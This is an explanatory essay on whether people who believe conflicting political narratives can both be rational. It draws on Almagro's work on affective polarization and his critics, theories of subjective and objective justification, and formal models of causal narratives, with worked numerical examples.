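# Subjective and Objective Rationality in Believing Conflicting Political Narratives

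## The question and the terms it needs

One question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds for belief, is whether two people can both be rational while believing things that cannot both be true. This question often comes up in politics, where people in the same country, and often in the same family, believe conflicting narratives. A political narrative is a story that selects, orders and explains political events and presents someone or something as to blame or at risk. In 2025 and 2026, the philosophers Manuel Almagro, Michael P. Lynch and Neftalí Villanueva discussed such cases in print, and much of their exchange was about what "rational" means.

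The question goes back to a family gathering in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the north coast of Africa, which Almagro (2025) describes early in *The Rise of Polarization* and keeps returning to. He had always thought of his relatives as roughly left-wing, since they were generous to immigrants and active in their community. When he came back after some years studying philosophy in Granada, his parents held views close to those of Spain's far right, and one relative said he meant to vote for Vox, the far-right party, in the coming national elections. Yet their daily lives had hardly changed, and they still worked with charities and helped people in need. The way they talked about politics in general had shifted, and that was enough to shift their votes.

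On Almagro's account, he and his relatives could hold contradictory narratives and both be rational. He rejects the idea that they had stopped thinking and he had not, partly because he had changed too. At university he had taken up a narrative of his own, one that made sense given his experience and way of life, and he doesn't claim to have reasoned from a purer position. Psychologists speak of motivated reasoning when the conclusion a person wants to reach steers the reasoning, and in Almagro's view this "is simply human reasoning".

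Lynch (2026), in *Political Narratives and Concrete Democratic Hope*, accepts a good part of this, but he calls the word "rational" slippery. People on both sides of a political conflict can be equally rational in one sense, while in another sense a person who believes a falsehood without evidence is not rational, however well the belief fits the rest of their life. Lynch thinks one can hold both views at once, provided one distinguishes the two senses.

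### Affective polarization

Almagro's conclusion about his family is part of a larger claim that affective polarization can be rational. A society is affectively polarized to the degree that its members regard the other political side with hostility, for example as untrustworthy, ignorant or hateful. This differs from ideological polarization, in which people's opinions on policy move apart. Two parties can agree on most questions of tax and health care while their supporters detest each other.

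The idea of affective polarization entered political science in 2012, when Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes proposed measuring the division of the American public by social distance instead of policy preferences. They found that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disliked, even loathed, their opponents. The standard measure is a survey question called the feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 scores 55. According to the University of Arizona, whose voter project uses this score, warmth toward one's own party has stayed fairly constant in the United States while dislike of the other has grown. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reported another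 rise in affective polarization in the 2024 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters.

Almagro disagrees with most of the field about what people's answers express. In an interview for the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2026), he describes a "standard story" in which polarized people (usually "the others") defend their identity at all costs and close themselves off to reason. In a review of Almagro's book, Haro Marchal (2025) lists four assumptions behind this story: partisans are irrational, they are insincere, they don't really believe what they say, and they don't really disagree with their opponents. On this view, political talk is close to cheering for a team. Almagro denies three of the assumptions and qualifies the one about belief, because he thinks people's general pronouncements often fit badly with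 their particular judgments.

In *Précis of The Rise of Polarization*, Almagro (2026) defines being affectively polarized as having a high degree of confidence, "in the abstract", in the political narratives that go with a certain political identity. A man in Ceuta may therefore be quite sure that immigration threatens his country and still help the immigrant family next door, because his certainty shows mostly in how he talks in general terms and how he votes. Almagro thinks this mismatch is common. Haro Marchal reports that Almagro cites studies in which many people who call themselves conservative take more liberal positions on concrete issues, and that he thinks people with a wider mismatch are more confident in the abstract claim.

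Survey respondents who say they hate the other side, then, may be conveying how sure they are of their own side's central ideas. In *Philosophy as Resistance*, an essay for general readers on the Blog of the APA, Almagro gives several possible reasons for such confidence: an idea has good evidence behind it, is compelling in light of past experience, comes from people who care about us, or fits what we already believe.

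This change of definition matters to the argument because it is fairly clear how evidence could support a person's confidence in a claim, but much less clear how it could support a rating of 20 degrees. Someone who keeps to the 2012 definition could grant that Almagro's relatives had reasons for their confidence and still find partisan hostility unreasonable. Aarón Álvarez-González and Aida Roige, writing in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy's *Book symposium on Manuel Almagro’s The Rise of Polarization* (2026), conclude that he may have identified a related form of polarization that doesn't clearly count as affective. The label makes little difference to the question of rationality, which is about whether the confidence is reasonable.

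### Credence

Almagro calls this confidence credence, which is a degree of confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 1 that it will rain tomorrow is certain it will rain, a person with a credence of 0 is certain it won't, and a person with a credence of 0.7 expects rain but would not be astonished if it stayed dry. In the everyday sense of belief, by contrast, a person either believes something or doesn't. Philosophers also call credence subjective probability because it reflects a particular person's experience, information and judgment.

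Credences have to hang together. Take two claims about a town where crime has gone up:

- A: immigration alone caused the rise.
- B: cuts to the police alone caused the rise.

A and B cannot both be true, though both may be false. By the rules of probability, one person's credences in them can add up to no more than 1:

credence in A + credence in B ≤ 1

So a resident whose credence in A is 0.8 can give B at most 0.2. But the rule applies to one person at a time, so her neighbour can have a credence of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. Each of them is consistent, even though they disagree sharply.

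That requires only arithmetical consistency, which is a low standard. Someone could have a credence of 0.99 that the mayor is a ghost and keep all their other credences consistent with it. Almagro makes the stronger claim that two people can have exactly the same information about a statement and give it quite different credences without either being irrational. Lynch suspects that Almagro relies on this a little too much, since if people can be equally rational in their confidence, it should also be possible for them to be irrational in it.

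Unlike A or B, a narrative is more than a single claim. When Almagro speaks of credence in a narrative, he means, at least in part, credence in its core ideas, which a person can have more or less reason to accept.

### Justification, and what it is for

A belief is justified when there are good grounds for holding it. A justified belief can still be false, as when a juror convicts on strong evidence without knowing that someone planted it. Beliefs can also be true without being justified, like that of a gambler who feels sure of the winning number and turns out to be right. The question about Ceuta depends on this distinction between justification and truth, because if justification guaranteed truth, two people with incompatible beliefs could never both be justified.

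"Good grounds" is still ambiguous, because the same belief can have different kinds of grounds. Epistemic rationality is judged by the aim of believing what is true. Practical rationality is judged by how well a belief or an action serves a person's interests, including their comfort and their standing among friends. Lynch says that loyalty to an identity can make it practically rational for some partisans to be epistemically irrational. Commitment to an ideology can be in a person's interest because the ideology reflects who they aspire to be, so giving it up would amount to denying themselves. The commitment may serve this interest even if it came from an unreliable way of forming beliefs.

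A man whose friends, church and job are all tied to one party hears solid evidence that its leader took bribes. If he accepts it, he could lose most of what he has. Rejecting it would do him very little harm, since his one vote will almost certainly not decide anything. He may do well by the practical standard to dismiss the evidence, but he does badly by the epistemic standard, because these consequences have no bearing on whether the leader took the money.

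If this were all Almagro meant by calling his relatives rational, Lynch would have little to dispute. Almagro means more. He thinks that conflicting political commitments can be *epistemically* rational, in at least one sense, and so Lynch draws a further distinction within epistemic rationality itself. It is an established one, which he traces to work by Alvin Goldman, William Alston and others in the 1980s:

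- A belief has subjective justification to the degree that the believer's own experiences, evidence as they understand it, and other beliefs support it.
- A belief has objective justification to the degree that methods of inquiry that are in fact reliable, meaning that they tend to lead to the truth, support it, whatever the believer thinks of those methods.

A belief can pass one test and fail the other in ordinary circumstances. Suppose a woman has read the same local newspaper for thirty years, and every report she could check was accurate. Last spring a new owner began inventing crime stories to sell copies. The woman doesn't know this, so when she reads that burglaries in her town have doubled, she believes it. Her belief passes the subjective test because all the evidence she has supports it, but it fails the objective test because reading that newspaper is no longer a good way to find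 out about crime. It would fail even if the invented story happened to be true.

The example resembles the Ceuta case if broadcasters, politicians and friends take the newspaper's place. The relatives' new views may have fitted everything they had lived through and heard, and Almagro's may likewise have fitted all he had lived through and heard in Granada. Both sides would then have subjective justification, and Lynch regards it as uncontroversial that two people can have it in equal measure for opposite beliefs. This leaves open how good either side's sources were. The relatives' kindness toward immigrants does not settle that either, because it bears on how deeply they held their new opinions, not on whether they had good grounds for them.

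### The exchange

Almagro, who teaches at the University of Valencia, published his book with Routledge in 2025. Lynch, of the University of Connecticut, and Villanueva, of the University of Granada, who has worked with Almagro on polarization for years, both endorsed the book before publishing their criticisms in a 2026 symposium. The symposium also includes the paper by Álvarez-González and Roige, and two others on how narratives build political identities and how the setting affects the opinions people voice.

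Lynch submitted his comment in September 2025, and the journal accepted it in June 2026. Villanueva's came out on 15 July 2026. Villanueva (2026) recalls in *A Plea For Neutrality* that he and Almagro used to be "on the same side", both believing that polarization can happen to anyone and makes nobody irrational. He began to worry when he saw defenders of Donald Trump's presidency use a similar idea, the good sense of ordinary people, to argue for unchecked presidential power. His comment is about whether a scientist can present a finding as a politically neutral fact if, as Almagro holds, no standpoint is neutral.

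All three place themselves on the political left, and most of their examples of bad political belief come from the right. The definitions don't depend on those examples, so a reader can try them on other cases.

In *The Rise of Polarization Revisited*, a reply to his critics, Almagro (2026) agrees with Lynch that some methods of inquiry are objectively better than others and bring the narratives they support closer to the truth. He adds that people with different perspectives may disagree about which methods are better, and that facts alone may not settle the disagreement.

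## What a political narrative claims, and when two narratives conflict

To judge whether Almagro and his relatives were both justified, we need to know what each of them believed. But Lynch doubts that a narrative, as Almagro describes it, is something a person can believe.

Almagro defines a narrative as a presentation of events, information or ideas in a coherent order, which gives the actors roles and may leave its main point unstated. *Constructing and Invoking Partisan Identities Through Narrative* (Tosta, 2026) discusses one of Almagro's examples, a climate sceptic who grants that the climate is changing a little but adds that it has always changed, and complains of alarmism. The climate has always changed, but the sceptic uses this fact to make today's warming look like one more change in a long series, and to make unnamed people look like alarmists. Another speaker could start from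 the same fact, add that some past changes wiped out much of life on Earth, and tell a very different story.

In this sense, Almagro thinks narratives "reorganize" states of affairs instead of describing them. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought, in his early book the *Tractatus*, that language could show some things it could not state, and Almagro compares narratives to these things.

### Whether anyone can believe a narrative

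Lynch takes the comparison literally. Believing something means taking it to be true, so if narratives are neither true nor false, he can no more believe one than he can "believe a sunset". He could still admire a narrative, act on it or turn away from it. The same problem applies to credence, which is confidence that something is true.

One solution, which Lynch finds in Almagro's book, is that the confidence is in the narrative's core ideas. Almagro gives a different answer in his reply. He says he cited Wittgenstein only to stress that narratives do more than represent facts, and he sees nothing wrong with calling a narrative true. On his account, believing a narrative means acting in accordance with it in the relevant contexts. Someone who believes that freedom of expression is under threat will tend to bring up that narrative, give reasons for it and look more favorably on parties that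 endorse it. Someone with a high credence might also base their vote on the narrative or be unwilling to listen to people who reject it.

A lot depends on which settings count as "relevant". Almagro holds that whoever ascribes a belief makes that judgment, and that the facts alone may not settle it. Almagro imagines a politician who defends a claim in public and disowns it in private. We would probably conclude that the politician doesn't believe it, because the private remark seems to count for more. If we then saw the politician act on the claim in another private setting, we would have to reconsider.

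Suppose the man in Ceuta who is sure that immigration threatens his country votes for Vox and drives his Moroccan neighbour to hospital the same afternoon. Someone forecasting the election should count him as a believer, but someone wondering whether the neighbour can rely on him should go by the drive to hospital. Almagro's account allows for both, since he would say the man believes the narrative, but only in the abstract.

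That seems a fair description of the man, but whether the drive goes against the narrative depends on what the narrative claims. If the claim is that immigration on its present scale strains public services, helping one neighbour is consistent with it. If the claim is that immigrants as such are dangerous, his kindness is some evidence that he doesn't believe it. So we can't tell which acts accord with a narrative without some idea of what would make it true, and Almagro still needs the core ideas for that.

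Votes indicate credence only roughly. A woman who has a credence of only 0.3 that a dam is about to fail may still vote for the party that promises to repair it, because a flood would be terrible. Her neighbour, who is certain the dam will fail, casts the same vote.

### Endorsement in the abstract, and identity

Almagro gives a painful example of abstract endorsement from his own family. His grandfather once hit Almagro's father, then five years old, on the head with a branch and knocked him unconscious, wrongly thinking the boy had stolen a tomato plant. Almagro's aunt, his father's sister, later wrote in a book about her life that there was education and respect in those days and that there is no respect now. Almagro takes this as a sign of allegiance to the far-right narrative. He suspects that she disagrees with him only in the abstract, because she didn't raise her own children that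 way. He also insists that it is false to call such treatment education or respect, whatever one's ideology, though he allows that seeing this takes the right perspective. Even so, endorsing the claim only in the abstract doesn't make it any less false.

A mismatch between what someone says and does is also weak evidence that they lack a belief. Haro Marchal (2025) makes this point with a case from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she can't name anything he did and thinks he was kind to her. He is in fact racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle signs of it. Haro Marchal thinks Nour believes her host is racist even though she can't give reasons and her other judgments conflict with that belief. If so, the voter in Ceuta may believe his narrative in the ordinary sense, with "in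 the abstract" describing only where the belief has effects.

Tosta, a philosopher at the University of Cincinnati, raises a different objection to Almagro's book, which treats political statements as ways of expressing a political identity. People express what is inside them, such as anger or approval, and on Tosta's view an identity isn't inside anyone. A coach who yells may be expressing anger but isn't expressing "coachness", because yelling is something the coach does in a social role. Similarly, partisans *invoke* an identity when they use its narratives, and they become partisans partly by doing so. Partisans also impose identities on the people their narratives describe. Nobody chooses to be an "illegal", but when others apply the label, it can lead to detention or deportation.

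Almagro accepts much of this. By "expressing" an attitude he means taking part in a social practice, which brings him close to Tosta. Their remaining disagreement matters little for truth, since a sentence used to invoke an identity can still be false. The disagreement would matter for justification if partisans repeated their narratives only to signal their identity, because then there would be no belief to justify. Almagro, at least, thinks most of them are sincere.

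### The parts of an "invasion" narrative

Political narratives usually circulate in fragments. Tosta calls a phrase like "climate change is overexaggerated" a narrative judgment, meaning a short statement that makes sense only to people who know the longer story. You can recognize one by asking the speaker to explain it, because they then have to tell more of the story. Their explanation is also a practical way to find the narrative's core claims.

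Suppose someone who speaks of an immigrant "invasion" explains it like this. More people crossed the border illegally last year than in any of the ten years before. They have made our cities violent; look at the stabbing in the park. They are taking the country from us and we have to keep them out. This short speech contains several kinds of thing:

| Part | Example | Can evidence test it? |
|---|---|---|
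| Factual claim | Illegal crossings reached a ten-year high | Yes, by comparing yearly counts made in the same way |
| Causal claim | The arrivals made cities more violent | Yes, but with more difficulty, since other causes of violence may have changed too |
| Selection of events | The stabbing is in the story, while crimes by locals and the work immigrants do are left out | Only indirectly: a selection isn't true or false, but the suggestion that the stabbing is typical can be |
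| Evaluation | The newcomers are enemies and the country ought to keep them out | Not by evidence alone, though evidence bears on it |

Much of a political narrative's persuasive force comes from what the narrator selects. According to *Conflicting narratives and polarization on social media* (2025), narrators convey a political stance through the events they include and the roles they give to the actors, such as protagonist or antagonist. The word "invasion" by itself casts the people arriving as antagonists. Taken literally, it means that an organized force is entering to seize territory, which is false of people who come to look for work. If a speaker retreats to "I only mean that a lot of people are coming," the claim may well be true, but it no longer supports treating them as enemies.

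The word "illegals" allows a similar shift from one claim to another. As Tosta points out, the label makes it seem true by definition that the people it covers are criminals, and the same speakers use it in claims about violent crime. Whether someone is violent is a separate question from whether they entered a country without permission, and it needs its own evidence.

Some narratives make very few testable claims. Tosta notes that "make America great again" doesn't specify when America was great, what was great about it or how it will become great again, so listeners fill in the gaps themselves. Two people can repeat the slogan with entirely different core claims in mind.

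Separating the claims also answers Lynch's worry about credence, and it shows how hard it is to justify confidence in a whole narrative. Someone who has a credence of 0.9 in each of five core claims, and regards the claims as independent, should have a credence of about 0.59 (0.9⁵) that all five are true. Adding claims to a narrative gives it more ways to be wrong, even if the extra detail makes it more convincing.

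### When two narratives cannot both be true

Two narratives conflict most plainly when their core claims contradict each other. If one narrator says that illegal crossings rose last year and another says they fell, at least one of them is wrong, provided they mean the same border, months and way of counting. Sometimes there is no real contradiction because they are counting different things, as when one narrator's figure is for asylum applications.

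People can also agree on what happened but disagree about why. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) observes that political actors routinely answer one explanation of an event with another that assigns the blame or credit elsewhere. Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler's *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2025) uses recent debates over high inflation as an example. Hardly anyone disputed that prices had gone up, but some people blamed government spending, others blamed disrupted supply chains, and others blamed whichever party was in power without connecting the inflation to anything the party had done.

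Explanations like these conflict only when their claims are too strong to both be true. Government spending and supply chains can both have pushed prices up, but they can't each have caused most of the rise. The claim that spending had no effect also contradicts the claim that it had some. Rival explanations also lead to different predictions about what would happen if the government changed course, which is often why people argue about them.

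Blaming the party in power for a problem can be wrong even when the problem does tend to get worse under that party. Eliaz and colleagues describe a coalition that usually does not tax wealth, so inequality tends to rise while it governs. A rival coalition can point to this record and promise to reduce inequality by keeping the first coalition out of office, without proposing a wealth tax either. In this example tax policy causes the inequality, so a change of government alone would not reduce it.

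Two narratives can differ in emphasis without conflicting. One resident of a town talks about the hospital's waiting list, which has grown since the population went up. Another talks about the immigrant nurses without whom two wards would close. Both accounts can be true, and each resident could accept everything the other says. Their narratives become incompatible only if they add claims that clash, for instance that immigration has on balance made the hospital better or worse. Even without such claims, they may vote for opposing parties. They may also agree about all the effects of immigration but disagree about whether the country ought to admit more people. In that case they differ over values, and neither has to be mistaken about what happened or why.

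This affects how surprising Almagro's conclusion is. Unless someone spells out the threat and the enrichment, "Immigration threatens Spain" and "immigrants enrich Spain" could easily both be true, even though they sound contradictory. If he and his relatives disagreed only in this way, it would not be very surprising that both sides were rational. It is harder to explain how both sides could have good grounds when their core claims can't all be true.

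### Two stories about one record

Rival causal stories can fit the same data perfectly. Suppose a city has 100 districts. Of the 40 with many newcomers, 24 have high crime; of the 60 with few newcomers, 12 do. According to one story, newcomers raise crime. According to another, high-crime districts have cheap housing and newcomers settle where they can afford to. The figures can't separate the two, because the share of districts with both many newcomers and high crime comes out the same whichever factor one starts from:

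40/100 × 24/40 = 36/100 × 24/36 = 24/100

The stories differ over what would happen if no district had many newcomers. Under the first, every district would have a 12 in 60 chance of high crime, so about 20 districts would have high crime. Under the second, there would still be 36. Finding out which is right takes something like an intervention, such as assigning newcomers to districts by lottery. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a survey of this field by Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), mentions a 1990 study in which the economist Angrist used a draft lottery to estimate the effects of military service.

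Economists have built formal models of political narratives on this idea. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, treat a narrative as a causal diagram that runs from a policy to an outcome. The narrator chooses which other variables to include and where the arrows go. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The audience then fits the diagram to the historical record by the following rule:

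probability of a combination of values = product, over all the variables in the diagram, of the probability of each value given its direct causes in the diagram

Each probability on the right comes from the record and is accurate. The result can still be badly wrong if the arrows are.

In their main example, a country must decide how to treat a hostile regime abroad. Its policy can be hawkish or dovish, nationalism in the rival country can be strong or weak, and the regime either falls or survives. Suppose there are 100 past cases, half of them hawkish:

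| Policy | Nationalism | Regime | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Strong | Survives | 25 |
| Hawkish | Weak | Falls | 25 |
| Dovish | Weak | Survives | 25 |
| Dovish | Weak | Falls | 25 |

The regime fell in half the hawkish cases and half the dovish ones. In the model, policy does not affect whether the regime falls.

Eliaz and Spiegler call one story about this record a lever narrative (policy → nationalism → regime). In this story, tough policy stirs up nationalism, and nationalism keeps the regime in place. Nationalism was weak in 75 cases, and the regime fell in 50 of them, or 2/3. It never fell when nationalism was strong. Dovish policy always went with weak nationalism, so under this story it has a 2/3 chance of bringing down the regime. Hawkish policy went with weak nationalism only half the time, so its chance is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Someone who believes the story would therefore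 favor dovish policy.

The opposing story is an opportunity narrative: policy → regime ← nationalism. In this story, nationalism doesn't depend on policy, and a tough policy can topple the regime when nationalism is weak. Nationalism was weak in 3/4 of all cases. Under hawkish policy, the regime always fell when nationalism was weak and never when it was strong, so hawkish policy gets a 3/4 chance of success. The chance for dovish policy can't be calculated from the table alone, because the table has no cases of dovish policy with strong nationalism. Eliaz and Spiegler's formula gives 3/8, and even the most generous assumption gives only 5/8, so under this narrative the country should be hawkish.

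| | Chance that the regime falls under hawkish policy | Under dovish policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lever narrative | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Opportunity narrative | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Actual record | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two narratives are incompatible and both are false, but someone who hears only one can check every statistic in it and find no mistake. The mistakes are in the causal arrows, and they can be found by checking each narrative against the other's statistics. In the lever narrative, policy affects the regime only through nationalism, so when nationalism is weak, policy shouldn't affect whether the regime falls. But the regime fell in all 25 of the hawkish cases with weak nationalism and in only 25 of the 50 dovish ones. In the opportunity narrative, nationalism is independent of policy, yet it was strong in half the hawkish cases and in none of the dovish ones.

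Eliaz and Spiegler don't expect the public to notice. They assume that people adopt whichever pairing of narrative and policy gives them the most hope, because one voter's wishful thinking does that voter almost no harm. They add that someone who did notice might decide that all narratives are wrong and keep the more hopeful one. In their model, neither narrative wins permanently. The more often governments choose hawkish policy, the less hopeful the opportunity narrative becomes and the more hopeful the lever narrative becomes, so opinion swings back and forth, with hawkish policy in force about 59 percent of the time.

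Experiments give the model some support. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2023) showed people similar small tables with neutral labels such as "choice" and "payoff" to keep politics out. Lever and opportunity stories moved people's choices in opposite directions, though somewhat less than the model predicts. But people who saw both stories settled somewhere in between instead of picking the more hopeful one, and they moved only part of the way toward the correct answer when the researchers explained it to them. Some participants who had to write advice for others came up with false lever stories and acted on them, although nobody had paid them to mislead. So a person can arrive at a false causal narrative from accurate data without any partisan motive.

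Choosing the story that best fits the data can mislead, as can choosing the most hopeful one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, describe an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose the chance of success was the same for every company, and an investor initially considers every possible value of that chance equally likely. The probability of this exact record is then 1.7 percent, and the investor should give the sixth company a 57 percent chance of success. A promoter claims that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count in judging the next one. If so, the record had a probability of 8.3 percent, and the sixth company has an 80 percent chance. The false story fits better because the promoter made it up after seeing the results, and the investor in the model doesn't allow for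 that.

New information can sometimes settle a contest between narratives. In the model in *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a rival can refute a false causal link by revealing another variable, and people who have seen the refutation never return to the old story. They end up with the true account if, for every false link, someone eventually benefits from revealing a variable that refutes it.

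## Being justified from one's own point of view

Lynch defines subjective justification partly by a person's evidence as they understand it, which doesn't settle what happens when the person misreads that evidence. Someone can think a set of crime figures proves their point when the figures count against it. Whether such a belief is justified from the person's own point of view depends on which version of the standard one has in mind:

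- Support from the evidence a person has: the evidence really does make the belief likely, whether or not they see that it does.
- Support from the evidence as they understand it: they take their evidence to make the belief likely.
- Conformity to their own standards of reasoning: if they thought the matter over carefully, the belief would satisfy the standards they hold most deeply.

Evidentialism belongs with support from the evidence a person has. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that the quality of a believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. A document in a locked archive doesn't count, because the believer doesn't have it. But believers have no say in whether the evidence they do have supports the belief. (Feldman returned to the topic in 1988, in a paper that Lynch cites as a critical discussion of the whole distinction between subjective and objective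 justification.)

Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, explains the difference with the example of a host who has a duty to make a guest feel welcome. If we judge the host by the result, he has done his duty only if the guest feels welcome, but if we judge him by his own opinion, it is enough that he did what he sincerely thought would work. Someone might still say he should have known better, which points to a stricter standard that requires him to do what the facts available to him indicate will work. In the same way, a person can have adequate evidence for a belief, merely think they have it, or be justified in thinking so.

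Alston denies that a belief is justified merely because the believer thinks it is. His example is a man who believes that Menachem Begin, then a recent prime minister of Israel, will resign. The man's reason is that Begin has told the cabinet he will. That would be good evidence if it were true, but the man has only an unsubstantiated rumour of it, so his belief isn't justified, however sure he is of his grounds.

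The philosopher Richard Foley judges the rationality of a person's beliefs by that person's own standards. According to Alston's *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1989), Foley considers a belief rational for someone if, after enough careful reflection, they would regard holding it as an effective way to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. They would need an argument for the belief that they'd consider likely to lead from true premises to a true conclusion, and they would have to find no good reason to doubt the premises. The person doesn't have to actually carry out this reflection. But they can't make a belief rational by refusing to examine it, because the belief must be able to survive their own severest criticism, according to a 2005 review of Foley's later work, published in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*.

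### One set of figures, three verdicts

Suppose a district has 1,000 adults, 700 immigrants and 300 locals. Last year the police arrested 50 of them for burglary, 30 immigrants and 20 locals. That is about 4 percent of the immigrants and 7 percent of the locals. Assume that arrests are a fair guide to who commits burglary. Three residents know all these numbers.

Marta believes that immigrants are more likely than locals to commit burglary, because most of the people arrested were immigrants. She thinks the figures support her, but they support the opposite conclusion. Marta is a nurse. At work, she would never blame a drug for a rash just because most patients with the rash were taking it. She would ask how many patients without the rash were taking it. If she thought as carefully about burglary, she would reject her argument.

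Her brother Luis believes the same thing for the same reason, but he has no such standard. He would consider "most of them were immigrants" proof no matter how long he thought about it.

Their neighbour Ana believes that immigrants are no more likely than locals to commit burglary. She has misread the figures in the same way, so she thinks they count against this belief, but she holds it out of loyalty to her friends. She is a bookkeeper and would spot the mistake if she went through the figures.

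| | Support from the evidence they have | Support from the evidence as they understand it | Conformity to their own standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | No | Yes | No |
| Luis | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |

Marta and Luis hold the same belief on the same evidence, and Luis does better by Foley's test only because his standards are worse. Someone who calls a partisan "rational from their own perspective" may be praising them for a result that they, like Luis, owe to poor standards.

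Ana has good evidence for her belief, but she doesn't base her belief on it. Alston (1989) discusses a similar case from Roderick Firth. Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson have the same evidence that a coachman is guilty. Holmes reasons from the evidence, while Watson believes the coachman is guilty because he thinks coachmen tend to be criminals. On Foley's basic account, the belief is rational for both of them. Foley's stronger notion of rational belief requires Watson to believe, rationally, that some particular argument for the coachman's guilt is good. Alston replies that Watson could believe this and still base his belief in the coachman's guilt on prejudice.

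Partisans often know the best arguments for their side's political narrative. If they would have believed the narrative without those arguments, the arguments don't explain why they believe it.

### Goldman's weak justification

The mistakes so far were made by individuals, but Alvin Goldman's 1988 paper *Strong and Weak Justification* considers one shared by a whole society. Mattey goes through the case in *Reliabilism*, a set of university lecture notes. A man lives in a prescientific society with no notion of probability, statistics or experiment. His society approves of astrology, and he uses it to make a prediction. Goldman is torn over whether the man's belief is justified. The method is bad, and even if the prediction came true, we wouldn't say the man had known it would. Yet he has every reason to think the method is proper, and it is "beyond his intellectual scope to find flaws"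 in it.

Goldman concludes that there are two kinds of justification. Strong justification requires a method that is in fact reliable, whereas a person can have weak justification by being blameless in using a bad one. He proposes four conditions that together are enough for weak justification:

1. The method that produced the belief is unreliable.
2. The believer does not believe that it is unreliable.
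3. The believer has no reliable way of telling that it is unreliable.
4. There is no process that the believer considers reliable and that would lead them, if they used it, to believe the method unreliable.

The man in the example meets all four. One might object that he could have counted how many predictions came true. Goldman answers that the astrologers may have ways of explaining away every failure, and that the man is in no position to expose them.

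Condition 1 makes weak justification narrower than subjective justification. A woman who trusts an excellent newspaper may have plenty of subjective justification, but she isn't weakly justified in Goldman's sense, since her method is reliable.

A hypothetical voter, Tomás, gets his news from a radio station, a newspaper and three friends. All five tell him that illegal border crossings are rising, and he believes it, as he believes anything they agree on. In fact, crossings are falling, and all five sources got the story from one party's press office, which invents much of what it puts out. Tomás therefore meets condition 1.

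He also meets condition 2, and his sources' agreement makes him more confident. Suppose he thinks each source is four times as likely to report a rise if there has been one as if there hasn't. If the five sources were independent, their agreement would move him from even odds to odds of 1,024 to 1 (4⁵). But he doesn't know that they are all copies of one report, which by his own reckoning would give odds of only 4 to 1.

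Condition 3 is harder to judge. The man who trusted astrology lived in a society without statistics, while Tomás lives in one that publishes yearly counts of crossings. To learn from those counts, he would have to know they exist and have some reason to trust them over five sources that agree. Goldman grants that the idea of a method being "available" to a person is vague, because much depends on how hard the evidence is to get. So whether Tomás meets this condition depends partly on how much effort we think a voter should make.

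Whether he meets condition 4 depends on what he trusts. If his sources have convinced him that official figures are fake and that other journalists are liars, he may trust nothing that would correct him. But if he has a cousin in the border police whose word he'd take, and who would tell him that the radio station makes up its numbers, he fails the condition even if he has never asked her. He would also fail if he believed in a fortune-teller who was going to tell him that the radio lies, because the process he trusts doesn't have to be a good one.

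Tomás's sister has the same five sources and belief, but she changes the channel whenever a rival station comes on. The station is still within her reach, so if it is reliable and she could find that out with modest effort, she has a reliable way of checking her sources and fails condition 3. Whether she meets condition 4 depends on why she changes the channel. If she is convinced that the station lies, she is much like her brother. If she is afraid it would persuade her that her own sources can't be trusted, she probably considers it more reliable than she admits, and she fails condition 4 too.

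Other versions of the standard can be easier for Tomás's sister to meet. The evidence she has still favours her belief, partly because she has avoided the rest. Alston (1989) imagines a woman who wildly overrates her intuition, thinks she can tell just by looking at people that they betray confidences, and shields herself from contrary evidence. Her beliefs about whom to trust can still be rational by Foley's standard. But Tomás's sister knows that she has heard only one side, and this knowledge is part of her evidence. A juror who walked out before the defence spoke has weaker grounds for a guilty verdict than one who stayed and heard that the defence had nothing to say.

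Goldman's conditions also admit some people who seem to be at fault. Ernest Sosa, in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, notes that condition 2 concerns only the method that actually produced the belief. Suppose Tomás heard about the crossings on the radio but misremembers the source as a drunk in a bar, whose word he considers worthless. He doesn't think the radio is unreliable, so he meets the condition, even though he thinks his belief has no good basis. Sosa therefore adds that believers must not think the belief itself is badly formed.

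### Levy on misleading evidence

The philosopher Neil Levy would not regard Tomás as unusual. In *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* (2023), Levy argues that almost everyone forms and revises beliefs in response to genuine evidence, but that this evidence is subjective. He compares them to a detective in a crime story who arrests an innocent person because the real criminal has planted evidence. The detective is wrong but may well be rational.

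Most of our evidence about politics is testimony, meaning what other people tell us. Levy says we filter it by asking whether the speaker has been right before, shares our values, agrees with the majority or has relevant expertise. American conservatives identify universities with the left, and Levy thinks they are increasingly right to. They doubt that academics mean well by them, so they turn to apparent experts who share their values, and some of those experts tell them that climate change is a hoax. Levy thinks it is typically rational for them to believe this, since laypeople of any political leaning can't assess the science themselves and have to defer to someone. He blames their surroundings, where people with an interest in maintaining false beliefs imitate the signs of expertise.

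This is a good explanation of how someone could come to doubt climate science without being stupid or indifferent to the truth. It is less convincing as a defence of how sure some doubters are. Shared values are some evidence that a speaker doesn't want to deceive us, but very little evidence that the speaker understands the climate. A listener who relies on them may have grounds for a credence of 0.6 but not 0.95.

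Levy's claim also covers fewer people than it might seem to, because he thinks many who report bizarre political beliefs don't hold them. They may be showing support for their side, teasing the pollster or enjoying a conspiracy theory as a game. For Levy, a genuine belief guides behaviour wherever it is relevant and strengthens or weakens in response to evidence. But if a state that ignores evidence doesn't count as a belief, then people's beliefs follow their evidence partly by definition.

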